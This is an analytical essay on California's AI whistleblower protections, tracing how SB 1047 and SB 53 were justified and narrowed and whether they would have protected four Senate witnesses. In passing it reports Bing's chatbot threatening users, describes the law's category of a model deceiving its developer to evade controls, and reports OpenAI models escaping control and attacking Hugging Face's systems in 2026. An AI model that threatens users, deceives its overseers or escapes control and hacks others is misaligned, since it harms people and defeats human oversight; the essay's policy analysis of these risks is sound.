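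They then listed reasons to distrust the company, starting with the exit agreement. OpenAI had demanded their silence, they wrote, "in the absence of whistleblower protections". Saunders also used the cost of speaking out as evidence in the Senate a few weeks later, but here he and Kokotajlo explicitly tied it to the missing law. They didn't mention that Saunders had signed the agreement and Kokotajlo had refused, which would have made Kokotajlo's word more impressive and Saunders's perhaps less so.

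The rest of the list is about conduct. It includes the release in India, a major security breach, the firing of a colleague, partly for raising security concerns, and threats to users from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Saunders and Kokotajlo admitted that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because no one had yet built a truly dangerous system. That may be true, but it is hard to test. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could read the same list as evidence that companies make mistakes while the stakes are low and learn from them.

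The two former employees praised SB 1047 for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they thought balanced whistleblowing against companies' intellectual property. This was a concession, since in June both had signed a letter asking for the freedom to go public as a last resort. They also argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised voluntarily to the White House and at an international meeting in Seoul, and that the federal proposals OpenAI preferred offered no protection to whistleblowers.

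Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter came too late to have much effect on the whistleblower clause, which had covered dangers as well as violations since early July. They dated it the day the legislature printed its last amendments to the bill. They may have persuaded some Assembly members to vote for the bill six days later, or they may have hoped mainly to influence Newsom.

On 9 September, after the bill had passed, a larger group of about 120 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent Newsom a statement of support, Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. The signatories included the AI pioneer and former Google employee Geoffrey Hinton,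 Jan Leike, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

The arguments that Axios quoted are about danger and practicality, but some signatories were also taking a risk by signing. OpenAI employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employer on a bill it was trying to stop, which was unlikely to help their chances of promotion. Anthropic employees risked much less, because Anthropic had come to regard the amended bill as probably beneficial. A governor who wanted to treat the signatures as evidence of sincerity because signing was risky would have had to sort them by company, and even the OpenAI employees risked far less than Kokotajlo did.

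OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation. When CalMatters asked about Kokotajlo's comments and the company's treatment of whistleblowers, OpenAI pointed to its own whistleblower policy without criticising the bill's whistleblower clause. Meta, Microsoft and Google also said little about the clause, even in long letters to legislators that criticised other parts of the bill. They may not have minded it, or may have thought that opposing whistleblower protections would look bad.

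OpenAI's answer was relevant to whether its own staff could speak freely in August 2024, but less so to whether California needed a law, because SB 1047 would have applied to every developer of a large enough model.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom had hinted at his doubts in May, before the whistleblower clause was expanded. He told a symposium on generative AI that California should respond when the technology's own inventors asked for regulation, but warned against overregulating or chasing "a shiny object". He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September.

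In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He thought a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act.

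The veto message doesn't mention whistleblowers, the exit agreements, or the employees who had written to the governor. Broad-Cavanagh describes the veto as a rejection of AI whistleblower protections, which is accurate about its effect but doesn't explain the governor's reasons. He couldn't rewrite the bill, so he could have liked the whistleblower clause and still vetoed it. His silence shows only that he didn't consider the clause important enough to discuss.

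## How California justified the whistleblower clauses of SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise California on regulating the most advanced AI models. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 without waiting for their report. By March the bill consisted of two ideas from SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. By July, Wiener had added a requirement that developers publish their safety plans.

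The whistleblower clauses had been a small part of SB 1047, but for months they were half of SB 53, so the bill's supporters had to explain why AI employees needed protection. If California's legislators had the four Washington witnesses in mind, that explanation was the natural place to mention them.

### What employees know

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which staff wrote for a hearing on 8 April, gives the first long explanation of the clauses. Staff argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate large AI models without help from inside the companies, and that employees can recognise risks that outsiders might miss. They also described a "regulatory vacuum" in which companies may face few checks until harm has occurred. They wrote that whistleblowers are often the "last line of defense" when a company puts growth or profit ahead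 of the public.

With these reasons, staff came closest to using the content of the testimony, because the reasons depend on what employees could tell the state. They would be just as strong if no employee had ever lost anything by speaking. But staff didn't cite anything an employee had actually reported.

Staff warned that companies may release dangerous systems when employees can't safely speak up. That claim needed some evidence of the risks employees face, but staff gave no example of an employee who couldn't speak up safely. Saunders's sworn account of OpenAI's exit agreement, then less than seven months old, would have been a good example. The analysis has a single footnote, which cites a newspaper article about universities that can't afford AI chips.

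Perhaps staff saw no need for a vivid example, because the committee had received no letters of opposition in time for the hearing. It passed the bill 13–0. Wiener's statement in the analysis was just as general and didn't mention anyone a company had silenced. He said innovation depends on bright people having resources and "the freedom to speak their minds", and he criticised the new federal administration for removing safeguards.

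The argument from the bill's sponsors was closer to what Saunders had described. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill, and SB 53 had three: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Staff quoted a letter in which the sponsors and their allies wrote that companies generally offer or require broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which in practice can stop an employee from taking a safety concern to the government.

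The letter cites harm to whistleblowers as evidence in the same general way Grassley did for the federal bill a month later, without naming a victim or a culprit. It mentions OpenAI only as one of four companies that already had an internal process for reporting problems.

As staff summarised it in April, the bill barred any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped an employee from making a protected report, but did not mention contracts. By July the bill covered contracts too. A promise signed on leaving a company is more obviously a contract than a policy, so of all the changes to SB 53, this one best fits Saunders's complaint. But it fits the sponsors' letter equally well, and Wiener could have taken it from SB 1047, his earlier bill, which had already barred such contracts.

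### The governor's experts

The experts, officially the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, were led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report on 17 June 2025, and from then on the bill's supporters relied mainly on it.

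The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the working group's central passage on whistleblowers. The group observed that many existing protections cover only reports of broken laws. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be creating an obvious risk without breaking any law. The group said legislators might therefore consider protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

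This argument rests on content rather than on anyone's loss. The working group attributed its observation about existing law to earlier research surveying whistleblower protections in several jurisdictions, including the European Union and the US federal system. The passage that staff quoted does not mention former employees, exit agreements or hearings.

The working group's argument closely resembles what two of the witnesses had told Blumenthal. Toner had said that many of the practices that worry insiders are legal, and Saunders had asked for protection that covers suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes. The working group's example also resembles one of Toner's, the GPT-4 release in India, in which Microsoft breached an agreed procedure but did not obviously break any law.

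The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the idea was already circulating. The Right to Warn letter made the same point more than three months before the hearing. From July 2024, SB 1047 included protections for reporting some dangers that broke no law, and SB 53's sponsors explained the gap at length in April 2025, two months before the working group finished. The press had also reported the India release before Toner cited it. Anyone who compared whistleblower law with the few rules for AI would probably have noticed the problem on their own.

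Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the working group did or did not take the idea from the hearing. She guesses that the group would have made the point 95% of the time if it had, and 85% of the time if it hadn't. Finding the point in the report should then raise her estimate from 50% to about 53%:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

A citation, an unusual phrase or a copied mistake would be much better evidence. In 2024, for example, Assembly staff dated the Right to Warn letter two days too early. A later author who repeated the wrong date would probably have read the staff's analysis. The working group's passage on whistleblowers contains no evidence of this kind linking it to the Senate hearing.

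The July text of the bill also gave its own reason for the clauses in its opening findings, where the Legislature would declare that companies that study their own technology come to know much more about it than the public does, and that whistleblower protections are among the "key instruments to increase transparency". The working group had used the tobacco industry's research on lung cancer to illustrate how companies hide what they know, and staff used the same example. OpenAI's secret agreements would have been a more recent example, although they concealed employees' opinions as well as facts.

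The privacy committee's staff didn't examine the whistleblower clauses in detail in July because that was the Assembly Judiciary Committee's job. The Judiciary Committee had passed the bill 12–0 on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and privacy staff wrote that it had analysed the clauses thoroughly. Judiciary staff may have cited evidence that privacy staff left out, so the privacy staff's silence about former employees is weaker evidence than it first appears.

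### The September amendments

The whistleblower clauses became much narrower in the first week of September, a few days before the final votes. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show the main change, from protecting "an employee" to protecting "a covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The clauses also stopped protecting contractors.

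Wiener had amended the bill so heavily on the Assembly floor that it had to go back to the privacy committee. Staff wrote a second analysis for the new hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September. They listed the removal of contractors among more than a dozen changes and gave one reason for narrowing the bill, "to address opposition concerns". They pointed out that the bill would no longer protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

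The best-documented opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and TechNet, which represents technology companies. In a joint letter, the three groups objected to rewriting whistleblower law "for just one industry". They defended existing laws' focus on illegal acts, saying it lets everyone tell which reports qualify for protection. Researchers working on something new may disagree sharply about what counts as dangerous, so a company can't be sure in advance which complaints the law will protect.

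The groups and Toner largely agreed about what existing law covers. Toner thought it was a defect that the law protects only employees who report rule violations, while the groups thought this limit made the law clear. The groups' argument would be stronger if more rules applied to AI companies. They also made the doubtful claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law, protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health.

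The letter that staff reprinted can't have caused the September amendments, because the groups were commenting on the amended text. But they had also written to the committee in July, and they thanked Wiener for his recent changes. They still opposed the bill unless he amended it further, so if he narrowed the whistleblower clauses to win them over, he didn't succeed.

Supporters had much less time to react. Staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the amendments appeared late in the previous week. At least two of the listed supporters had backed an earlier draft and later criticised the narrower clauses: The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group. Their names on the list are therefore poor evidence that they approved of what the Legislature passed.

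According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener went through the main amendments at the hearing, including the new revenue threshold, the lower level of public disclosure and the penalties. He didn't mention that contractors had lost their protection, and no member asked about it. He described the purpose of the clauses in one sentence, saying that someone who sees something dangerous at an AI lab should be able to speak up "without fearing retribution from their employer". This is an argument from cost, because it assumes that employees fear retribution, but he gave no example of it.

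Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would care about following such a law. Bauer-Kahan answered at the end, partly by pointing to the whistleblower clauses. She said that bad actors won't identify themselves, but that most people inside these companies are "good actors who want to keep our communities safe", and the clauses would let them come forward. She added that the governor's working group had supported such protection.

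A year earlier, Bauer-Kahan had justified SB 1047's whistleblower clauses by saying that industry insiders felt muzzled by punitive agreements. For SB 53, she cited the insiders' good intentions and an expert report. Her appeal to good intentions, like Blumenthal's to "conscience and conviction", gave the insiders some credibility, but she didn't point to anything they had given up as evidence of those intentions. The report came from a panel that Newsom had appointed, so citing it was probably a better way to win his signature than recalling one company's agreements.

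The committee passed the bill by twelve votes to one, and the full Assembly passed it the next day. The Senate then had to approve the Assembly's changes. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), staff repeated much of the April case for whistleblowers, including the phrase "last line of defense". Their summary said the bill protected a "covered employee – as defined", but it didn't give the definition or mention that contractors had lost protection.

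Staff also printed a newer letter from the sponsors' coalition. Unlike the April version, its paragraph on whistleblowers doesn't mention non-disparagement agreements. It quotes the working group on conduct that is risky but legal, and presents the clauses as one of four recommendations that SB 53 carries out. The sponsors had replaced an argument based partly on what companies do to employees with one based on what experts had advised.

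### Names and words in the record

Saunders, Toner, Mitchell and Harris don't appear in the April analysis, the 11 September analysis or the transcript of that day's hearing. Nor do they appear in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Wiener quoted eight supporters in it, including AI researchers and the heads of technology companies, and none of them mentioned whistleblowers. He briefly mentioned the whistleblower protections in three places, but didn't mention retaliation or employees' shares.

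The word "equity" is misleading in these documents. At the September hearing, Bauer-Kahan used it to mean fairness. In the bill, it refers to shares. A catastrophic risk is partly a risk of more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, and the September amendments made clear that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards that sum. This amendment is unrelated to OpenAI's power to cancel departing employees' vested equity.

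Retaliation comes up often because the bill prohibits it, but only as something that might happen. OpenAI is also mentioned often, especially where staff describe its models, but never for how it treated its employees.

| Source | Main reason for protecting whistleblowers | Kind of reason | How OpenAI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary staff, April | Employees know what outsiders can't, and few rules exist | Content | Not in their own argument |
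| Sponsors' letter, April | Contracts can block warnings; dangerous conduct may be legal | Cost as evidence, in general terms, and content | As a company with an internal reporting process |
| Assembly privacy staff, July and September | Existing protections focus on breaches of law | Content, from the working group | As a developer of advanced models |
| Wiener at the September hearing | Employees should not fear retribution for reporting danger | Cost as evidence, without a case | As an example of a large company |
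| Bauer-Kahan at the September hearing | Insiders want to keep the public safe, and experts support the idea | Good character and content | Not at all |
| Sponsors' later letter, September | The working group recommended it | Content | Not in the whistleblower argument |

Nobody in the table treated an insider's personal sacrifice as a reason to believe them. Daniel Kokotajlo could have served as an example, because he risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Assembly staff cited him in a footnote in both July and September, but only for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress on which he was lead author. They didn't mention his refusal, which would have told them little about the subject they were discussing, how soon AI might match human abilities.

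The bill's listed supporters also included two groups connected to the earlier disputes. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Harris advised the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. Harris is therefore the most likely of the four witnesses to have carried an argument from Washington to Sacramento. But he hadn't spoken about whistleblowers when Blumenthal raised the subject, and the list of supporters doesn't show what the groups told legislators.

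### Who asked for the narrower clauses

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, tried to find out who had shaped the September amendments. It found that between 2 and 5 September, someone had replaced dozens of lines with wording that restricted access to the protections. The Legislature doesn't publish online records of who changes a bill.

When the reporter, Jason Winshell, asked Wiener about the changes shortly after the bill passed, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details from the rush at the end of the session. The newsroom later asked by email which people and organisations had taken part, and a spokesperson said the office couldn't answer. Three senior Wiener staffers didn't reply to repeated questions about who had made the changes and why.

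The newsroom then requested the Legislature's records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that dozens of companies and organisations had sent to other committees. In them, opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower clauses. The committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption that allowed but didn't require it to withhold them.

Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet before the vote, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly backed the bill. Politico had reported in July that Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions. None of this shows that a particular company asked him to drop contractors. Sponsors and opponents routinely discuss bills with their authors, and technical assistance could mean anything from correcting a definition to proposing a new one.

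At the hearing on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final amendments to SB 53 came from negotiations with "the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Wiener said much the same. The governor had vetoed the previous bill, so his staff had more power over the wording than any trade group, and Wiener had good reason to give way to them. Billen didn't say which side had asked for which change.

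Billen also said that the amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, but they seem to have moved the whistleblower clauses further away. The working group had seen stronger accountability benefits in protecting contractors and other third parties as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the amendments removed protection for contractors. Legislators continued to cite the working group's report in support of the clauses.

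Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, gave the clearest explanation of why the clauses were narrowed. He told the newsroom that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that protected insiders could do by revealing confidential information or creating bad publicity. If the law protected too many people, he said, more of them might use it unfairly. Encode had sponsored the bill and wanted it to pass, so he was defending a compromise his group had accepted. Still, he confirmed that the negotiations had covered the possible harms of protecting whistleblowers, and the ones he described were to the companies.

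The newsroom was also the only participant in the debate to connect SB 53 directly with the Senate hearing. It quoted Saunders on the threat to employees' equity and Mitchell on facing a company's lawyers alone, and it recalled Harris's warning about last-minute lobbying. It slightly overstated the testimony by attributing warnings like Saunders's and Mitchell's to all four witnesses, since Toner had talked about gaps in the law and Harris about lobbying. The timing of the September amendments matches Harris's prediction, but without the missing correspondence, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether lobbyists, the governor's staff or Wiener himself proposed them.

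## Whether SB 53 would have protected the four witnesses

SB 53 would have protected Saunders if he had reported a serious enough concern about OpenAI to California's Attorney General while he still worked there. It would have protected him much less after he left, and it would have given the other three witnesses almost no protection.

These answers assume, contrary to fact, that the law was in force at the time and applied to the witnesses' employers. The law took effect in January 2026, and it applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026. The list does not include Google, which had employed Mitchell, or Meta, which had employed Harris.

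### The clauses in the final law

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts the whistleblower clauses in the state's Labor Code. They mainly protect "covered employees", those whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gets at a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without permission, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
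- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A covered employee can report that the company has broken SB 53's other rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape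 the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to wait for anyone to get hurt. The law's list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. San Francisco Public Press misread this in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), which reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. When the newsroom asked Wiener, he correctly said he thought the protection applied before or after the harm.

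The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate for such a report, or make or enforce a contract that prevents one. The developer must also tell covered employees about these rights, through notices at work or in writing every year.

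Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors, except those accused in a report, see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter.

When an employee sues, the burden of proof shifts to the company in the same way as under Grassley's federal bill. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

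Lawyers disagree about whether she could also recover lost pay. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to court orders and legal fees. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, by Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, includes damages. LawAI also expects damages to be available. The law adds its remedies to those in other state laws, which supports the view that damages are available, but it never mentions back pay.

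California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024), also applies. It protects all employees, but only when they reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law. SB 53 created more violations to disclose by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and barring them from making misleading statements about those frameworks. If a large developer skips a safety test it promised in its framework, any employee can report that, whatever their job. This closes much of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories had complained about.

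### Saunders

Saunders was probably the kind of employee SB 53 covers, because he researched how to control AI, and losing control of a model is one of the law's listed incidents if someone is hurt as a result. LawAI thinks the law's definition of a covered employee probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could limit it to those specifically responsible for catastrophic risks. Under that narrower reading, OpenAI might have argued that a researcher working on methods for future systems wasn't managing the risk of incidents.

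His 10% forecast was too general to count as a specific danger under the law. His claim that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 was specific enough, but theft alone isn't a catastrophic risk. He would have had to explain what a thief could do with the model, and California's committee staff had thought it unlikely that a model like GPT-4 could cause harm on a scale similar to what the law covers.

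William Saunders would have had a stronger case if he had relied on OpenAI's own promises. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they protect the weights of their unreleased frontier models, and follow what they publish. If OpenAI had promised tight access controls for such a model and hundreds of engineers could bypass them, Saunders could have reported a violation without having to predict a catastrophe.

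Under SB 53, OpenAI could not lawfully have used its exit agreement to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. A contract that blocked such reports would have broken state law, so an employee could have reported the contract too, despite its secrecy clause. But SB 53 would still have allowed OpenAI to demand that Saunders never criticise it in public, and to threaten his vested equity if he did.

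SB 53 doesn't mention clawing back equity, as San Francisco Public Press objects, but it doesn't define retaliation either, so a court could well decide that cancelling someone's shares for making a protected report counts as retaliation. The clause about falling share prices only affects how to count property damage, though the newsroom suggests it limits what whistleblowers can recover.

Timing would have been a bigger problem for Saunders. Grassley's bill covers former employees, but SB 53 refers only to "an employee". OpenAI gave people sixty days to sign their exit papers, so some of them may have signed after their last day. A judge might think that a ban on silencing staff makes little sense if it ends when they leave, or might read "employee" literally. The general whistleblower law mentions former jobs only to stop an employer from punishing someone for having used these rights in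 an earlier job. Saunders would have been much safer if he had reported before resigning.

SB 53 would not have protected his interview with TIME, since journalists aren't among the people to whom a covered employee can report.

It is less clear whether his Senate testimony would have qualified. LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, point out that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. But the general law protects an employee who testifies before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", which seems to describe a Senate subcommittee. SB 53 strengthened this protection by forbidding contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures the general law protects.

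But testimony is protected only if it discloses a suspected violation, and much of what Saunders described was probably legal, such as promising customers a launch date before deciding how much safety work to do. His account of the exit agreement might have been the best-protected part, because other OpenAI whistleblowers had already told the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal law.

### Toner

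SB 53 would not have protected Toner, because she was a director of OpenAI and never an employee. The State of California's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, an official workplace notice about the state's general whistleblower law, defines an employee as a person employed by an employer. Early drafts of SB 53 also covered board members, according to San Francisco Public Press, but the final law does not. Grassley's bill would not help her either, since it protects employees and contractors.

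Her confidentiality duties would therefore have restricted her just as much when Hawley questioned her. Like any member of the public, she could have reported a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law would not have protected her from the company's response.

The anonymous channel might have helped her while she was still on the board. Quarterly reports from employees would have given the directors a source of information other than Altman, whom they distrusted. But employees might have hesitated to use the channel for fear of being identified. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if few people have access to the information they report.

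Better information might have changed how the board voted on Altman, or when. It would not have protected Toner's seat after the vote.

### Mitchell

Mitchell's concerns about bias and unexamined training data would not have met SB 53's danger threshold. A biased model can disadvantage millions of people without killing or seriously injuring anyone, and the harm usually accumulates over many separate decisions. Bias also doesn't involve any of the three kinds of model behaviour the law lists. Mitchell might not have been a covered employee either, because she led an ethics team and the law covers people responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents.

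The general law would have been more useful to her. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be violations of discrimination law, and inequity at Google was among her complaints. She would still have had to answer Google's claim that she removed confidential documents. The law doesn't stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, so her case might have depended on what the documents contained.

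An engineer named Devin Kim is now trying a similar argument against Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight allege that xAI fired him for complaining that its Grok model discriminated against racial groups and could help people build weapons. They link the weapons complaint to a federal law on spreading weapons information, and the bias complaint to California's policy against discriminatory AI. They also link the bias complaint to consumer law, because Kim believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok as unbiased. Some of these links are indirect, and a court may not accept them.

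Kim lost his job two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so his lawyers rely on the older laws. Under SB 53, his weapons complaints might have qualified for protection without a link to another statute, since he says he had moved to the safety team full-time that July. His bias complaints would still have needed that link. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, a pressure that SB 53 doesn't mention either.

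### Harris

Harris worried mainly about elections, deepfakes and harmful content. Deceiving voters can do great damage to a country, but not the kind that SB 53 covers. LawAI points out that the law also leaves out cyberattacks and other crimes, however large, that a person directs a model to commit. Deepfakes, too, are usually made by a person directing a model.

An employee who found child sexual abuse images in her company's training data could use the general law, because the images are illegal. SB 53 would not have protected Harris's article about LLaMA in *The Guardian*, because he published it in a newspaper after leaving Meta. Harris has also never said that Meta punished him, so there is no known penalty that the law would have prevented.

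SB 53 would therefore have removed only part of one witness's risk.

| Witness | Known cost or risk | What SB 53 would have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | His job; a threat to his vested equity | OpenAI could not have used the threat to block a protected report, at least while he worked there | The threat over public criticism; the salary he gave up by resigning |
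| Toner | Her board seat; confidentiality duties | More information from employees while she was a director | Both the loss of her seat and the duties |
| Mitchell | Her job | Probably nothing | A claim under older law, and a dispute over documents |
| Harris | No known penalty | Nothing | No known loss to remedy |

### Criticism and defence of the clauses

The law's critics mostly agree that it covers too few people and too few dangers. LawAI objects that under the law's wording a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. It also objects that the effects of a new technology are very hard to estimate in advance. LawAI slightly overstates the problem by describing the threshold as fifty deaths, because serious injuries count too. But the requirement that the harm come from a single incident is an obstacle, since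 a model could harm hundreds of people in separate incidents and never reach the threshold.

The main defence of this clause is that an employee doesn't have to prove her prediction. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about an early draft with a threshold of 100 people, praised the "reasonable cause" test for this reason. The group, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, thought the bill was designed to cover extreme risks and attract little opposition. It still wanted a lower threshold, arguing that not retaliating against staff is a small burden for companies. That seems right, although a lower threshold would protect more disclosures, and companies also worry about losing trade secrets.

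Luskin criticizes the law more broadly, arguing that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, and that outside auditors and most ordinary employees may know about dangers they have no right to report. LawAI sees some merit in the narrow definition because people who manage these risks will probably make better-informed reports. But employees have to decide whether to speak up without knowing whether a court would find that the definition covers them.

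It is similarly unclear whether SB 53 protects contractors. Greenberg Traurig notes that California defines employment broadly, and advises developers to make sure their contractors follow the new rules too. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also think a good lawyer could argue that the law covers some contractors. An independent testing firm would have a much weaker argument, and a developer can still use a non-disclosure agreement to stop such a firm from warning anyone about a catastrophic risk.

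Ganz and Koch mainly object that the law relies too heavily on employees. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but if it later discovers a new danger, it generally doesn't have to report the details until harm has occurred. An employee who knows about the danger must then decide whether to risk her job. Ganz and Koch hope the Office of Emergency Services will reduce the burden on employees by demanding detailed assessments from companies. The law's text supports that hope only modestly, since it requires the office to set up a way to receive summaries and lets developers propose their own schedule.

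The law also does little to deter retaliation. Under the general whistleblower law, an employer can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is less than 0.002% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. SB 53's $1 million penalties apply to violations of its safety and reporting rules, not to retaliation. LawAI thinks a lawsuit for damages could be a stronger deterrent. Luskin adds that California employees can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds. She also notes that SB 53 allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration, which Grassley's bill would forbid.

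The other large gap in SB 53 is protection for public disclosures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted to protect employees who go public when officials fail to act or the danger is urgent. But a public warning can reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model, and Saunders had praised SB 1047 for protecting only disclosures to officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but LawAI notes that it doesn't guarantee anonymity to employees who report to the Attorney General.

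### The law in 2026

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI rejected this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous.

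SB 53 would have protected an OpenAI employee who made the same allegation to the Attorney General if she had reasonable cause to believe it, even if OpenAI turned out to be right. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out and reached Hugging Face's systems. The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called the choice of a narrower law than SB 1047 a mistake. A covered employee who had seen the danger beforehand might still have been able to report it, because the models escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack, but she would have needed reason to think such an escape could cause catastrophic damage. She might therefore have had a right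 to warn about something that OpenAI had no duty to report even after it happened, an imbalance that Ganz and Koch had criticised.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These changes would give every employee more violations to report under the general law, but wouldn't rewrite the whistleblower clauses. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

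Reports also need to reach someone who can understand them. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a leading AI company doubted that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch's organisation ran the survey, and people who chose to answer it may have been warier than their colleagues. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

There is no public sign yet that a covered employee has used the new protections. From January 2027, the Attorney General must each year send the Legislature and the governor anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

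## What the public record can show about why lawmakers were persuaded

Lawmakers don't always give the reasons that moved them. Public praise for the risks Saunders took is weak evidence that those risks changed a senator's mind, because praise is easy to give. Silence about them is also weak evidence that they didn't, because a senator promoting a bill will usually give whichever reason she thinks will win over her colleagues.

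It is easier to work out how much a sacrifice ought to move a legislator who thinks about it carefully.

### What a sacrifice is worth as evidence

Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that a former employee is sincerely worried about AI and that he is exaggerating for some other reason. She guesses that 10% of sincerely worried employees would give up their equity in order to speak, and that 2% of insincere ones would, perhaps because they expect a book contract. She then learns that this man gave his up. Her estimate that he is sincere should rise from 50% to about 83%:

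(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

The result depends on the ratio between the two guesses, here five to one. Guesses of 50% and 10% would give the same answer.

Keeping the equity is much weaker evidence about an employee's sincerity than giving it up. Under the same guesses, 90% of sincere employees and 98% of insincere ones would keep theirs, so learning that someone did should lower a legislator's estimate that they are sincere only from 50% to about 48%. The fact that Saunders signed OpenAI's exit agreement, while Kokotajlo refused, is therefore a poor reason to doubt Saunders.

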